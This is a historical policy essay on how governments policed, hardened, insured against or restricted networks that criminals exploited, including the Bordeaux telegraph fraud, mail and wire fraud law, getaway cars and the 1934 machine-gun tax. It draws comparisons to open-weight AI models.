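# When societies tolerated criminal exploitation of new networks and when they restricted them, with lessons for open-weight AI

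## What can a society do when criminals exploit a new network?

A network is a shared system that carries messages, people, goods or money between many users, together with the devices needed to use it. Criminals have exploited networks such as the post, the roads, the telephone system, card payments and the internet. Governments and companies have usually responded by catching offenders, insuring victims and making the crimes harder to commit. Occasionally, a government has also limited the technology itself. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish models that anyone can download, so governments must again decide whether to restrict a technology or only pursue the people who misuse it.

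American bank robbers of the early 1930s relied on fast cars and machine guns. At the House hearings on *H.R. 9066* (1934), Attorney General Homer Cummings described gangs that escaped across state lines "in a high-powered car". Congress replaced that bill with a narrower one that left out pistols and revolvers, and passed it as the National Firearms Act. Congress did not restrict cars, but it put a $200 tax on each transfer of a machine gun, roughly the price of the gun, and required existing owners to register their weapons within 60 days. The Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation and Regulation of Firearms* (1934) reprints the House committee's reasoning that the gangster "must be deprived of his most dangerous weapon".

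### Four responses

Policing means finding and punishing offenders while leaving the technology open to everyone else. The federal government took this approach to car crime with the Dyer Act, which punished interstate traffic in stolen cars. Time's *Undoing Dyer* reported 2,123 convictions under the act in 1929. It also reported that pursuing car thieves had at one stage occupied a third of the Justice Department's secret operatives full time.

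Hardening means changing the network or its likely targets to make a crime harder or more expensive to commit, or easier to detect. In 1963 Germany introduced steering locks on both new and old cars, and car theft fell substantially and stayed lower, according to criminologist Ronald Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997).

Insurance pools losses from crime, and insurers often require customers to take specific precautions. An insurer that covers computer attacks may examine a firm's systems and how the firm manages them before setting its premium.

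Restriction is a legal limit on who may have, make, share or use a technology, and it applies before anyone has committed a crime. It therefore falls on lawful users too, most of whom would never have done any harm. How heavily it falls on them varies a great deal, and American weapons law of the early 1930s happens to contain all four grades:

1. A ban on private use. A 1932 act for the District of Columbia barred private persons from possessing machine guns, with exceptions for soldiers, police, banks, licensed dealers and carriers of mail or money.
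2. A licence or registration. Under the federal act of 1934 a private person could still buy a machine gun, but had to supply fingerprints and a photograph, and the seller had to pay the tax.
3. A limit on one component or function. The federal act also covered silencers, including silencers for ordinary rifles that it otherwise left alone. A silencer is a separable component, meaning a device or function that criminals need and most lawful users do not, so that a legislature can restrict it alone.
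4. A ban on specialised criminal tools. The District's act prohibited blackjacks and metal knuckles. In 1934 Representative James Frear wanted Congress to deal with gangsters' armoured vests as well, calling them "purely a matter of criminal use". Cummings had left them out for fear of asking for too much.

Measures higher on this list generally burden lawful users more. The categories overlap, though. A tax that doubles the price of a gun is formally a registration scheme but works almost like a ban, and the federal firearms bureau (ATF) acknowledges in *National Firearms Act* that Congress meant "to curtail, if not prohibit" the trade.

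### Who should pay for prevention

Hardening costs money, and the party that could do it is often not the party that suffers the crime. The standard treatment of this problem comes from accident law. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argued that, on efficiency grounds, the law should put the cost of accidents or pollution on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them", a party lawyers now call the least-cost avoider. Often nobody knows who that is, in which case they would put the cost on the party that can most easily bargain with the true least-cost avoider to correct the misallocation. They treated efficiency as only one ground for allocating a cost, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice.

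Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the sum of three costs: the cost of injuries and the precautions against them, the cost of spreading risk, and the cost of administering the system. Insurance by itself spreads risk, and it reduces injuries only if the insurer's conditions change what people do.

An invented example shows how much it can matter who bears a loss. A payment company has 100,000 customers. Each year thieves empty 1,000 accounts, taking $300 from each, for a total of $300,000. The company could add a confirmation step that costs $120,000 a year and stops two thirds of the thefts, which would cut the yearly loss to $100,000.

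| Yearly cost | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| To the company, if customers bear the thefts | $0 | $120,000 |
| To the company, if it must refund customers | $300,000 | $220,000 |
| To company and customers together | $300,000 | $220,000 |

The step would save the group as a whole $80,000. While customers bear the thefts, however, the company would spend $120,000 and get nothing back, so it does not buy the step. Customers cannot easily buy it themselves either. It is worth $2 a year to the average customer and would cost $1.20 a head, but someone would have to organise 100,000 people and collect the money, and if that costs more than 80 cents each, the step is no longer worth buying. A law that makes the company refund its customers solves the problem without ordering any particular security measure. The company would then pay $300,000 in refunds without the step, or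 $220,000 for the step and the remaining refunds, so it installs the step. It may well pass the whole $220,000 on in fees, but customers would then pay $2.20 each instead of losing an average of $3.

The example leaves out carelessness. Customers who are sure of a refund may guard their accounts less well, and an increase in the remaining thefts from $100,000 to $180,000 would erase the gain.

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compared banks in the United States and the United Kingdom. An American bank generally had to refund a disputed card transaction or show that the customer was cheating, while British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. British banks spent more on security, contrary to what the simple model predicts, and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming "lazy and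 careless" because they knew that complaints would go nowhere. Liability can therefore affect how well an operator spends its security budget, as well as whether it spends at all. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes, but it is evidence against judging an operator's effort by its budget.

Sometimes a society can disrupt crime through a third party whose help the offender needs, rather than through the offender, the victim or the owner of the weak system. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term gatekeeper liability for legal responsibility imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The broader set of cases he considered includes accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The strategy supplements the punishment of wrongdoers, and he treated its practicality and cost as open questions, as with any other means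 of enforcement.

Gatekeepers are easiest to use at a chokepoint, where most use of a technology must pass through a few firms or places. Cummings had one for machine guns in 1934. He believed that only Colt made the type gangsters used, and the company had already agreed with his department to distribute it more carefully. No one had comparable control over the supply of getaway cars.

### What offenders do next

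Clarke's situational crime prevention is the most developed body of work on hardening. Its premise is that a crime needs an opportunity as well as a motivated offender, and that the opportunity is often easier to change than the offender. Practitioners take one narrowly defined type of crime and alter its setting so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward or is harder to excuse. Clarke listed 16 techniques in 1997, and Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reproduces a later chart of 25.

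One of the sixteen techniques, "controlling facilitators", covers the tools used in crime, such as guns and telephones. When telephone subscribers in New Jersey became able to see callers' numbers, obscene and annoying calls fell by about a quarter. Everyone could still use the telephone, but callers lost some anonymity, which mattered a lot to offenders and presumably less to most other people.

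Displacement, the movement of crime to another target, method or place after one route is closed, is the usual objection to such measures, but it is less common than critics suppose. Guerette and Bowers, in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (2009, reprinted 2017), reviewed 102 evaluations of situational projects and found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 27 percent showed the opposite effect, a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that a project covered, and displacement, where it does occur, tends to be smaller than the project's gain. Clarke's own catalogue does include examples of displacement. Thieves beat early steering locks in Britain and America with slide hammers, and some robbers turned to petrol fires when the New York subway bullet-proofed its token booths.

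These figures are good evidence that crime doesn't always move elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence about worldwide networks. The projects Clarke describes mostly protected car parks, shops, housing estates and stations, where an offender who moves on has to find another suitable place. A fraudster working by email can reach the next victim much more easily.

A dual-use technology serves both lawful and criminal purposes, so any limit on it also burdens lawful users. At the 1934 hearings, Representative David Lewis asked whether gun owners should accept rules as rigid as those for motorists. Karl Frederick, president of the National Rifle Association, answered that cars were "a much more essential instrument of crime than pistols". Representative John McCormack objected that a weapon, unlike a car, is inherently dangerous. Frederick was judging the machines by how much criminals depended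 on them, while McCormack was judging them by their purpose. Frederick's test made the car the stronger candidate for restriction, but he was arguing against strict pistol licensing, not for restricting cars. He did accept that machine guns were a proper subject for separate legislation.

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's or a partner's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. The operator of a closed model is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because it can watch for misuse and refuse service, and a legislature can make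 it liable if it does not. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer needs no further cooperation from the developer. Of the responses above, policing, insurance and hardening targets remain available. Restriction does too, but it would have to cover the publication, possession or use of the weights.

The history of older networks offers evidence on when societies tolerated criminal exploitation and when they did not. It also suggests measuring marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what criminals could already do by other available means. A fraudster who uses an open model to write a letter they could have written unaided, or with a closed model, does not add to the open model's marginal risk.

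### How far the comparison can be trusted

There are few cases, and they are less independent than they look. The drafters of the machine-gun bill copied the plan of the Harrison Anti-Narcotic Act, partly because courts had already upheld similar language, so the two laws are not separate evidence of how societies respond to crime.

Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because a dramatic ban produces hearings and court rulings, while a network that nobody thought of restricting leaves few records. The literature on hardening favors successes. Clarke's book is subtitled "Successful Case Studies", and he chose its 23 studies from three or four times as many. He lists some failures in his introduction, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often hardening works.

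The four responses overlap in practice. Vehicle registration is a restriction by the definition above, but Clarke classifies it as property marking. When Illinois began registering vehicles in 1934, thefts fell to about 13,000 from 28,000 the year before, though two years of figures from one state are not enough to separate the effect of registration from other influences on car theft. The machine-gun law was partly a policing tool. Assistant Attorney General Joseph Keenan conceded the "grave possibility" that criminals would go on getting firearms, but he hoped for a simple charge that would put a gangster behind bars once the police had caught him with one.

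A government's reasons for adopting a response do not show whether it worked. Cummings told the committee that he did not know how the bill that became the 1934 act would work out. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that people charged with possessing an unregistered weapon had a valid defence, since registering could have given state prosecutors evidence against them. ATF says the ruling left the act "virtually unenforceable". Congress rewrote the registration rules that year, and the Court upheld the new rules in 1971.

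## Why did France close its telegraph to private users while the United States prosecuted fraud by post and wire?

In 1837, France made it a crime to send telegraph signals without the government's permission. The law came soon after two bond traders had used bribery to send messages over the state telegraph. American swindlers also exploited the post, the telegraph and the telephone, but the United States prosecuted them, barred some kinds of mail and cut off particular users, while leaving the networks open to everyone else.

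### The Bordeaux fraud

The French telegraph of the 1830s was optical. Claude Chappe and his brothers had started it during the Revolution as a chain of towers 8 to 10 kilometres apart, each with three movable arms on top. An operator watched the neighbouring tower through a telescope and set his own arms to match, and the next tower copied him. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field 1994) describes codebooks with 92 pages of 92 entries each. One signal gave the page and the next gave the line, so two signals could stand for any of 8,464 words or phrases. The operators had no codebook, so they could not tell what they were passing on.

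In Bordeaux, François Blanc and his twin brother traded government bonds, whose prices followed the Paris exchange. News of Paris prices took several days to arrive by mail coach, and a trader who heard sooner could buy before a rise or sell before a fall. The telegraph was much faster, but it carried only official messages. Two popular accounts, by the security writer Schneier, in *1834*, and in Amusing Planet's *The World’s First Cyber Attack Happened Nearly Two Hundred Years Ago* (2019), give the steps of the fraud:

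1. An accomplice in Paris got the market news to a telegraph operator at Tours, whom the brothers had bribed.
2. While relaying a routine government message, the operator added a false signal that showed which way the Paris market had moved the day before.
3. He then sent the signal for "ignore the last one", which operators used to correct honest mistakes.
4. Every tower from Tours to Bordeaux copied both the error and the correction.
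5. A former telegraph operator watched the tower outside Bordeaux through a telescope, noted the false signal and told the brothers.
6. The clerk at the end of the line left out the cancelled signal and delivered the government's message intact.

The brothers needed very little of the network's capacity. Whether a price rose or fell is one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer. A signal chosen from 92 equally likely possibilities carries log₂ 92, or about 6.5 bits, so one false signal was more than enough to report the direction of a price change.

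The choice of Tours probably also had a technical reason. Only certain stations on a French line, such as Orléans on the Bordeaux route, wrote messages down, decoded them and encoded them again. A clerk at Orléans would probably have removed any error that someone had added between Paris and there. Every Prussian station kept a written record, which would have made a suspicious pattern of errors easier to find, but the French lines ran significantly faster without records at every station, and the government had built the telegraph for speed.

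The scheme ran for about two years, and nobody caught the brothers by examining the signals. It ended after the operator at Tours fell ill in 1836 and confided in a friend who he hoped would take his place. According to Amusing Planet, the friend reported him.

The court tried the brothers but did not convict them. Schneier's explanation is that France had no law against misusing a data network. The state had kept the telegraph to itself by controlling the towers and codebooks, and had never made it a crime to send private signals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the French penal code already punished the bribery of officials, and neither popular account explains why that was not enough. Both accounts also draw on the journalist Tom Standage, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

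### Ferrier's line and the law of 1837

For a short time, there was a lawful way to get the kind of news that the Blancs stole. The government allowed Alexander Ferrier to run a private telegraph line that carried exchange prices from Paris to the port of Rouen, then shut it down. Field dates the closure to 1834, "in the aftermath" of the Bordeaux scandal, but the scandal broke in 1836, so it cannot have caused a closure in 1834.

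The later date for the scandal has better support. France's postal museum, the Musée de La Poste, dates the fraud to 1834–1836, and the legal newspaper *Gazette des Tribunaux* covered the case in December 1836 and January 1837. The year of the closure is less certain. Field may have dated the closure to the year the fraud began, or the government may have closed the line in 1834, in which case the exposure of the Blancs had nothing to do with it.

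The law of 2 May 1837 covered much more than the Blancs' offence. Anyone who sent signals from one place to another without authorisation, by telegraph or "by any other means", faced a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. The court also had to order the equipment destroyed.

The museum presents this monopoly as a consequence of the fraud, and the timing fits. The failed trial had shown that prosecutors had no offence to charge, and the law created one a few months after the case reached the newspapers. The case may also have helped settle the debate over private telegraphs. Opinion had been divided, and the law passed only because the interior minister pressed hard for it.

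There is more evidence, however, that the state already wanted the monopoly. Before his death in 1805, Chappe proposed renting the telegraph to merchants and bankers, sending out a government-approved newspaper, and transmitting national lottery results. The government accepted only the lottery proposal, because it was losing money to local speculators who went on taking bets after the official betting office had closed and before the results arrived. Faster results stopped this practice.

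Chappe's proposals had concerned the state's own telegraph. Whether to allow private ones first became a question in 1833, before the Blancs are supposed to have started. The regime had taken power in the revolution of 1830 and was afraid of another. In May 1834 it made destroying a telegraph, or seizing a telegraph post by force, a crime punishable by detention. It had reason to worry about its opponents controlling a private network, whether or not anyone was cheating on bonds.

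The wording of the 1837 law supports this reading. The law applied even to independent lines like Ferrier's, which had no connection with the state's towers. A ban on bribing operators or inserting signals into official messages would have been enough to address corrupt operators. The fraud probably affected when the law passed, and perhaps how easily, much more than it affected what the government wanted.

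The law gave incomplete protection against another Blanc scheme. It threatened offenders with prison, but a bribed operator could still add an error and cancel it, and traders who couldn't buy early news lawfully had just as much reason to pay him. Other countries were less restrictive about private lines. Barnard Watson ran commercial lines in Britain, Johan Schmidt built one from Hamburg to Bremen in the early 1840s, and in 1840 a Philadelphia broker set up a line to New York for stock prices and lottery information.

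France may have lost little by forbidding private telegraph services, at least while the telegraph was slow and worked only in daylight and clear weather. Field argues that early price news is worth a great deal to the first trader who has it, but much less to society once everyone has it.

### Admitting the public in 1850

Keeping the public off the electric telegraph meant giving up more economic benefit than keeping them off the optical one. The optical line from Paris to Bordeaux carried about 12 bits a minute, whereas Morse's apparatus carried about 60 and also worked at night and in fog. In Field's view, the electric telegraph's main economic contribution was to let railways and other firms coordinate trains, goods and stocks over long distances. An optical line could not have done this, because railways need messages to arrive on time in all weather.

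In 1849 the interior minister, Jules Dufaure, told the Assembly that private use of the electric telegraph would be no more dangerous than the railways, provided that the state alone transmitted the messages and could suspend the service. The resulting law of November 1850 took effect in March 1851. It kept the state's control of the lines, but it let in anyone who could prove their identity, on several conditions:

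- The sender had to sign the message and write it in "ordinary and intelligible language".
- A clerk copied the whole message into a register, except for newspaper items and railway business.
- The telegraph director could refuse a message in the interest of public order or morals, subject to appeal to the minister or a local official.
- The receiving office could refer a message that might disturb the peace to the authorities, who could delay or withhold it.
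- The government could suspend private messages on one line or on all of them.

The law also protected users from telegraph officials, who faced three months to five years in prison for breaking the secrecy of a telegram. The price still kept most people from using the telegraph. A twenty-word message sent 500 kilometres cost 9 francs.

The language rule excluded private ciphers because a clerk could not judge a message he couldn't read. Other European states had similar rules. The international convention signed in Paris in 1865 relaxed these rules by allowing private ciphers between countries that accepted them. The restriction was awkward for lawful businesses because telegrams were expensive, and firms wanted codes that packed a long phrase into a word or two, as the state's own codebooks did.

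The plain-language rule was also a weak defence against people who had arranged a signal beforehand. Two traders could agree that "Mother is well" meant that bonds had risen, and the sentence would pass inspection. Such a rule makes it difficult to send long secret messages, but it can't stop someone from sending one bit. This limitation is also relevant to governments' later attempts to control encryption.

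### Fraud by post and wire in America

The American post was also a state network, but it served the public. By 1872 people relied on it for letters, newspapers and money, so nobody could seriously have proposed reserving it for officials to keep swindlers out.

When Congress revised the postal laws that year, it added a section on fraud. The section made it a crime to devise a scheme to defraud that depended on correspondence by post and then send or collect a letter to carry it out. The maximum penalty was a $500 fine and eighteen months in prison, and judges were to consider how far the scheme had abused the post office. Representative John Farnsworth, who sponsored the revision, apparently had this section in mind when he spoke of "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions generally" in the big cities who fleeced people in the country.

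This is policing in the sense used earlier, because an honest advertiser needed no licence and postmasters did not have to approve anyone's letters. The Supreme Court also read the offence broadly. In *Durland v. United States* (1896) it held that the offence covered false promises about the future as well as lies about existing facts, so the seller of a worthless investment could be convicted even if he had lied only about what it would earn.

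Prosecution usually comes after victims have paid, but the 1872 act also gave the Postmaster General a faster tool, the fraud order. If he had satisfactory evidence that someone was using the mail to obtain money by false pretences, he could tell local postmasters to stamp registered letters to that person "Fraudulent" and return them, and to refuse to pay that person's money orders. Congress extended the power to ordinary letters in 1895. A swindler under such an order could still write to victims but could not receive the replies containing their money.

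The Postmaster General could issue a fraud order without a conviction, so an order could also ruin a lawful business. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Supreme Court sided with a school that claimed to heal through the power of the mind. The justices reasoned that the value of such treatment was a matter of opinion, so the Postmaster General could not treat it as proven fraud. Two years later, in *Public Clearing House v. Coyne*, the Court upheld the power to issue fraud orders.

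Lotteries led Congress to restrict what people could mail. It had restricted lottery mail since 1868, but the Louisiana State Lottery Company still sold most of its tickets outside Louisiana. In 1890 Congress banned lottery tickets, lottery circulars and newspapers carrying lottery advertisements from the mail, and allowed prosecution where a banned item arrived as well as where someone had posted it. The post worked as before for everyone who did not sell or advertise lotteries. Officials still needed a warrant to open sealed mail under *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), in which the Supreme Court had also upheld the exclusion of lottery circulars.

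The mail ban hurt the company but also pushed some of its trade elsewhere. The ban was not the only cause of the lottery's decline, because Louisiana's voters also refused to renew its charter. The company moved to Honduras, and ticket sellers turned to private express firms. Congress responded in 1895 by banning the carriage of lottery tickets across state lines by any means. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Champion v. Ames* (1903), a case about tickets that an express company had carried from Texas to California.

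Private companies ran the American telegraph from the late 1840s, but Congress passed no general law against fraud by wire until 1952, more than a century after Morse's first line. Until then, federal prosecutors could charge a telephone swindler only with some other offence, such as mail fraud if the swindler had also posted a letter. The 1952 statute, modelled on the mail fraud law, set a penalty of up to five years in prison for sending an interstate message by wire, radio or television to carry out a scheme to defraud.

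The Wire Act of 1961 made it a crime for anyone in the business of betting to use interstate wires to transmit bets on sporting events, or information that helped people place them, but exempted news reports of those events. It also required the network's operators to act against illegal gambling. If a law enforcement agency notified a telephone or telegraph company in writing that a customer was using a line for illegal gambling information, the company had to cut off the line after giving the customer reasonable notice. The company was immune from damages for complying, and the customer could challenge the decision in court.

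The telephone company thus became a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, but its duty was narrow. It did not have to listen to calls, look for bookmakers or decide who was guilty. This kept the burden on other subscribers low, but also meant the duty worked only when the authorities could already identify the line.

It is hard to measure how much crime these laws prevented. Long records of convictions show that prosecutors found them useful, but convictions rise with enforcement as well as with fraud. The gambling law was also limited by geography. By the late 1990s, bookmakers in the Caribbean were taking American bets by internet and telephone, and an American notice could not shut down their offices. Prosecutors could still prosecute people who came within their jurisdiction. In 2000 a New York jury convicted Jay Cohen, who had run a betting company in Antigua and returned to the United States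 to contest the charges.

### What ownership and the number of users explain

State ownership made the French restriction easier to enforce, because the government already controlled the towers and had no telegraph company to buy out or compensate, apart from a small operator like Ferrier. But the American government also owned its postal service and left it open to private users. The larger difference was the number of private users each network had when the government chose its response.

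| Network and period | Owner | Private users at the time | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French optical telegraph, 1837 | State | Almost none | Any unauthorised transmission |
| French electric telegraph, from 1851 | State | People who proved their identity and could afford it | Ciphers and messages that officials refused |
| American post, 1872–1895 | State | The general public | Fraudulent schemes, lottery mail and named recipients |
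| American telegraph and telephone, 1952–1961 | Private companies | The general public | Fraudulent schemes, betting businesses and their lines |

The French case is informative because the state kept ownership of the telegraph while changing its rule on private use. Once railways and merchants had a strong use for the telegraph, the state admitted them and inspected their messages instead of excluding them. Demand may not have been the only reason, since the revolution of 1848 had also replaced the monarchy with a republic, and the electric telegraph could carry private traffic with less disruption to official messages than the earlier system.

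The number of users is also partly a result of earlier policy. France had few private telegraph users to object in 1837 because it had refused Chappe's proposals to allow private use. A government that keeps a network closed from the start can therefore restrict it later with little opposition, and the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how useful an open network would have been.

Other differences between the two countries cannot be separated from these. American courts limited what postal officials could open or exclude, while French ministers feared insurrection and faced fewer legal obstacles. The American laws also came decades later, when people understood the value of a public communications network. An American optical telegraph in the 1830s would be a fairer comparison. In 1837, the year of the French monopoly, Congress considered a line from New York to New Orleans,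 partly for commercial use, but the electric telegraph arrived before anyone built it.

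## Why were machine guns registered and taxed when getaway cars were not?

Governments registered and taxed both cars and machine guns. New York began registering cars in 1901, and other states followed long before Congress required anyone to register a machine gun. Car registration was meant to help officials identify cars, and the fee was a small part of a car's price. The machine-gun tax of 1934 was meant to deter sales and was high enough to do so. Governments probably treated the two differently mainly because millions of people drove cars lawfully and had organised to defend them, while very few private citizens had a lawful use for a machine gun.

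### What the car changed

The Bonnot gang, a group of French anarchists, were early users of getaway cars. In December 1911 they shot a bank messenger in a Paris street, took his bag and drove off in a limousine they had stolen the week before. Most Paris police then travelled on foot, by bicycle or on horseback. Fast cars in France had carried registration numbers since 1901, but the number on a stolen car led police only to the owner it was stolen from. By May 1912 police had killed or arrested the gang's leading members, and France placed no new restrictions on private motoring.

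American robbers soon worked in the same way. The historical essay *Stealing Cars* (2014) describes five men who held up two employees at a Bronx building site in 1925, took $2,000 and escaped in a victim's car. Workmen chased them on foot, but the car was soon out of sight. Cars were also worth stealing to resell. A thief could alter the serial number, swap the engine block and sell the car with forged papers. Ford made theft easier by using only 24 key patterns for the lockable starter it offered in 1919 and stamping the code for the right key on the starter plate.

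Estimates from the time put American car thefts in 1925 at 200,000 to 250,000. Americans had registered about 17 million cars by then, so thieves took just over 1 percent of them that year. Los Angeles had about 1,300 thefts in 1916 and more than 10,000 a decade later, according to *Automobile Theft and the 1920s City Scene*. Much of that increase reflects the growing number of cars. Owners in Los Angeles recovered 85 to 89 percent of stolen cars, which suggests that many thieves abandoned the cars after using them for a ride or another crime.

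The car also exposed a weakness in American policing. A state's officers generally had no authority in the next state, which a driver leaving Chicago or Kansas City could reach in less than an hour. Thieves could sell a stolen car where nobody was looking for it, and robbers could leave the jurisdiction before the local police organised a pursuit.

### How governments and insurers responded to car crime

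In 1919 Congress passed the Dyer Act, formally the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act, which made it a federal crime to knowingly take a stolen car across state lines, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The act also let federal agents pursue people they wanted for other reasons. Marose's *A Public Enemy's Life in the Fast Lane* describes how the bank robber John Dillinger broke out of an Indiana jail and drove a stolen car into Illinois. That drive allowed the FBI to lead the nationwide manhunt. Bank robbery did not become a federal crime until May 1934, two months after the escape.

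Catching thieves in a large city was harder. Detroit had 11,259 car thefts in 1928. Fewer than one in ten led to an arrest, and courts convicted a quarter of the people arrested, so at most about 2.5 percent of thefts ended in a conviction. Chicago police complained in 1922 that their worn-out Fords could not keep up with a hold-up car travelling at 60 miles an hour. Police departments gradually bought faster cars, and in 1928 Detroit began radioing patrol cars, so officers already on the road could receive a description of a getaway car.

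Courts also gave officers more power to search cars. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), Prohibition agents stopped a car near Grand Rapids, Michigan, and found 68 bottles of liquor behind its upholstery. The Supreme Court held that officers could search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to think it carried contraband. It reasoned that a driver could leave the area before officers obtained a warrant.

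Insurers set up a bureau in 1912, later named the National Automobile Theft Bureau, which investigated thefts and kept records of stolen vehicles. In the early 1930s underwriters also refused to insure cars against theft in several African American districts of Chicago except by special arrangement, though they denied that race was the reason.

Of these measures, registration and number plates burdened every car owner, but only mildly, because almost anyone who paid the fee could comply. States later added certificates of title, which recorded who owned a car and made it harder to sell one without proof of ownership. The *Carroll* decision reduced all motorists' privacy somewhat, although officers still needed grounds to suspect a particular car. Better locks added a little to the price of a car. The Dyer Act and police radios put almost no burden on law-abiding drivers beyond the taxes that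 funded them.

### How motorists resisted limits on the car

Road deaths gave Americans a stronger reason than crime to restrict cars. Cars killed more than 200,000 people in the United States during the 1920s, many of them pedestrians and children. Norton shows in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that judges, juries and newspapers mostly blamed drivers. The law also favored pedestrians. In 1923 a New York traffic judge explained that "nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all", and that the state could limit or withdraw the privilege.

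That year more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for an ordinance that would have required every car to have a governor, a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. The ordinance would have restricted the machine itself, and would also have made cars poorly suited to getaways. Motor clubs and car dealers campaigned against it, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

Organised motorists then tried to change what people expected of a street. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared that publicity about casualties would lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on driving. He set out to persuade city residents that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians had to take more responsibility for their own safety. Car interests had money, national organisations and a growing number of sympathetic drivers, and by 1930 they had largely succeeded. Norton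 argues that neither technical progress nor a democratic majority made this outcome inevitable.

The dispute was about safety, so it is only indirect evidence about crime policy. But it shows that the car's usefulness alone did not protect it from restriction; that also took political effort. Those efforts had already succeeded by the time Congress took up gangsters' weapons in 1934. A serious limit on cars would have had to overcome the same opposition for a much smaller reduction in harm.

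### What Congress did about machine guns

The Thompson submachine gun could fire up to 600 rounds a minute. At least 27 states restricted or banned such fully automatic weapons before the federal act, starting with West Virginia in 1925, according to the political scientist Robert Spitzer in TIME's *Guns Were Much More Strictly Regulated in the 1920s and 1930s* (2015). Some of these laws also covered semi-automatic guns, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger, if they could fire more than a set number of shots without reloading.

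Attorney General Cummings told the House that a machine gun "ought never to be in the hands of any private individual", but he proposed a tax and a register rather than a ban. *That Time Mob Violence Inspired Gun Control in America* (Bullard, 2016) attributes this choice to the Constitution and to views at the time about the federal government's role in policing. The National Firearms Act covered machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. Its $200 tax equaled nearly six weeks' income, based on an average of about $1,780 a year reported in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Tax targeted '30s crime*.

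Successful gangsters could afford the $200 tax, but Cummings expected them not to register their guns and planned to prosecute them for that, much as prosecutors had convicted Al Capone of tax evasion. The register therefore gave federal prosecutors a charge they could bring, much as the Dyer Act did in Dillinger's case.

Congress removed pistols and revolvers from the bill, even though handguns were far more common than machine guns in ordinary crime and a gunman had fired a pistol at President-elect Roosevelt in February 1933 and killed the mayor of Chicago. Many Americans kept a handgun for protection. Milton Reckord of the National Rifle Association (NRA) argued that a pistol made the weakest woman "the equal of the burliest thug", and said the association would "go along with" a bill limited to machine guns and sawed-off shotguns. Representative Doughton explained the removal by saying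 that law-abiding owners should not have to give fingerprints as if they were gangsters.

Congress dropped handguns from the bill that covered machine guns, and this is the best available evidence on why it treated machine guns and cars differently. One committee considered pistols and machine guns together, in response to the same crimes, and kept the clause on machine guns, which had few lawful owners. Congress might have spared cars because they are not weapons, but that cannot explain why it spared pistols. In 1934, cars and pistols both had many lawful users and organisations that spoke for them.

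### Did the National Firearms Act reduce crime?

The act had a clear effect on the legal market. By 1937 federal officials reported that machine-gun sales in the United States had practically ceased. Its effect on crime is much less certain. Spitzer told Bullard that the law was "very effective", but he gave no figures, and several other things changed at about the same time:

- Prohibition ended in December 1933, which took away much of the income that gangs had been fighting over.
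- Police killed Bonnie Parker and Clyde Barrow in May 1934, before Roosevelt signed the act on 26 June. Federal agents killed Dillinger on 22 July, four days before it took effect.
- Congress passed other crime laws that year and expanded the FBI's powers.
- More than half the states already had machine-gun laws of their own.

The national homicide rate fell by roughly a third between 1933 and 1940, but machine guns had accounted for only a small share of killings, so the act cannot explain much of that decline. Crime statistics at the time did not separate machine-gun crimes from others. Comparing states that already restricted machine guns with states that did not may not isolate the act's effect either, because gangs and guns both crossed state lines.

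A tax on sales also could not stop criminals from stealing guns. Dillinger's associates took submachine guns from Indiana police stations in 1933, and Barrow stole automatic rifles from National Guard armouries. Hundreds of illegal machine guns remained in circulation after 1934. The act probably made it harder for new criminals to get machine guns, and it gave prosecutors a charge to use against those who already had them. It probably contributed to the decline in criminal use of machine guns, but nobody can say how much.

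Crimes with registered machine guns appear to have been very rare since then. This is only weak evidence that registration prevented crime, because people willing to give the government their fingerprints were unlikely to be planning crimes anyway. But it does suggest that registration kept most dangerous buyers out of the legal market.

The $200 tax was worth about $3,800 in 2019 money when Congress set it, but Congress left the amount unchanged and inflation slowly weakened it. In 1986 Congress imposed a much stronger limit through an amendment to the Firearm Owners Protection Act, a law that otherwise mostly relaxed gun rules. The amendment barred private people from acquiring any machine gun that was not lawfully registered by 19 May that year. Owners could keep and sell the older guns, but because the supply was fixed, prices for many models rose to tens of thousands of dollars.

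The freeze made it much more expensive to buy a machine gun legally, but criminals have got around it by fitting semi-automatic pistols with small conversion devices that make them fire automatically. Federal law treats each device as a machine gun, yet American police recovered more than 5,000 of them between 2017 and 2021, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the previous five years. Some can be 3D-printed from digital files, which creates a separate problem for a law designed around manufacturers and dealers.

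### Compulsory immobilisers

Early car locks were easy to beat, and steering locks had mixed results. The strongest evidence that built-in security can reduce car theft comes from the later electronic engine immobiliser. It blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by joining wires. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998.

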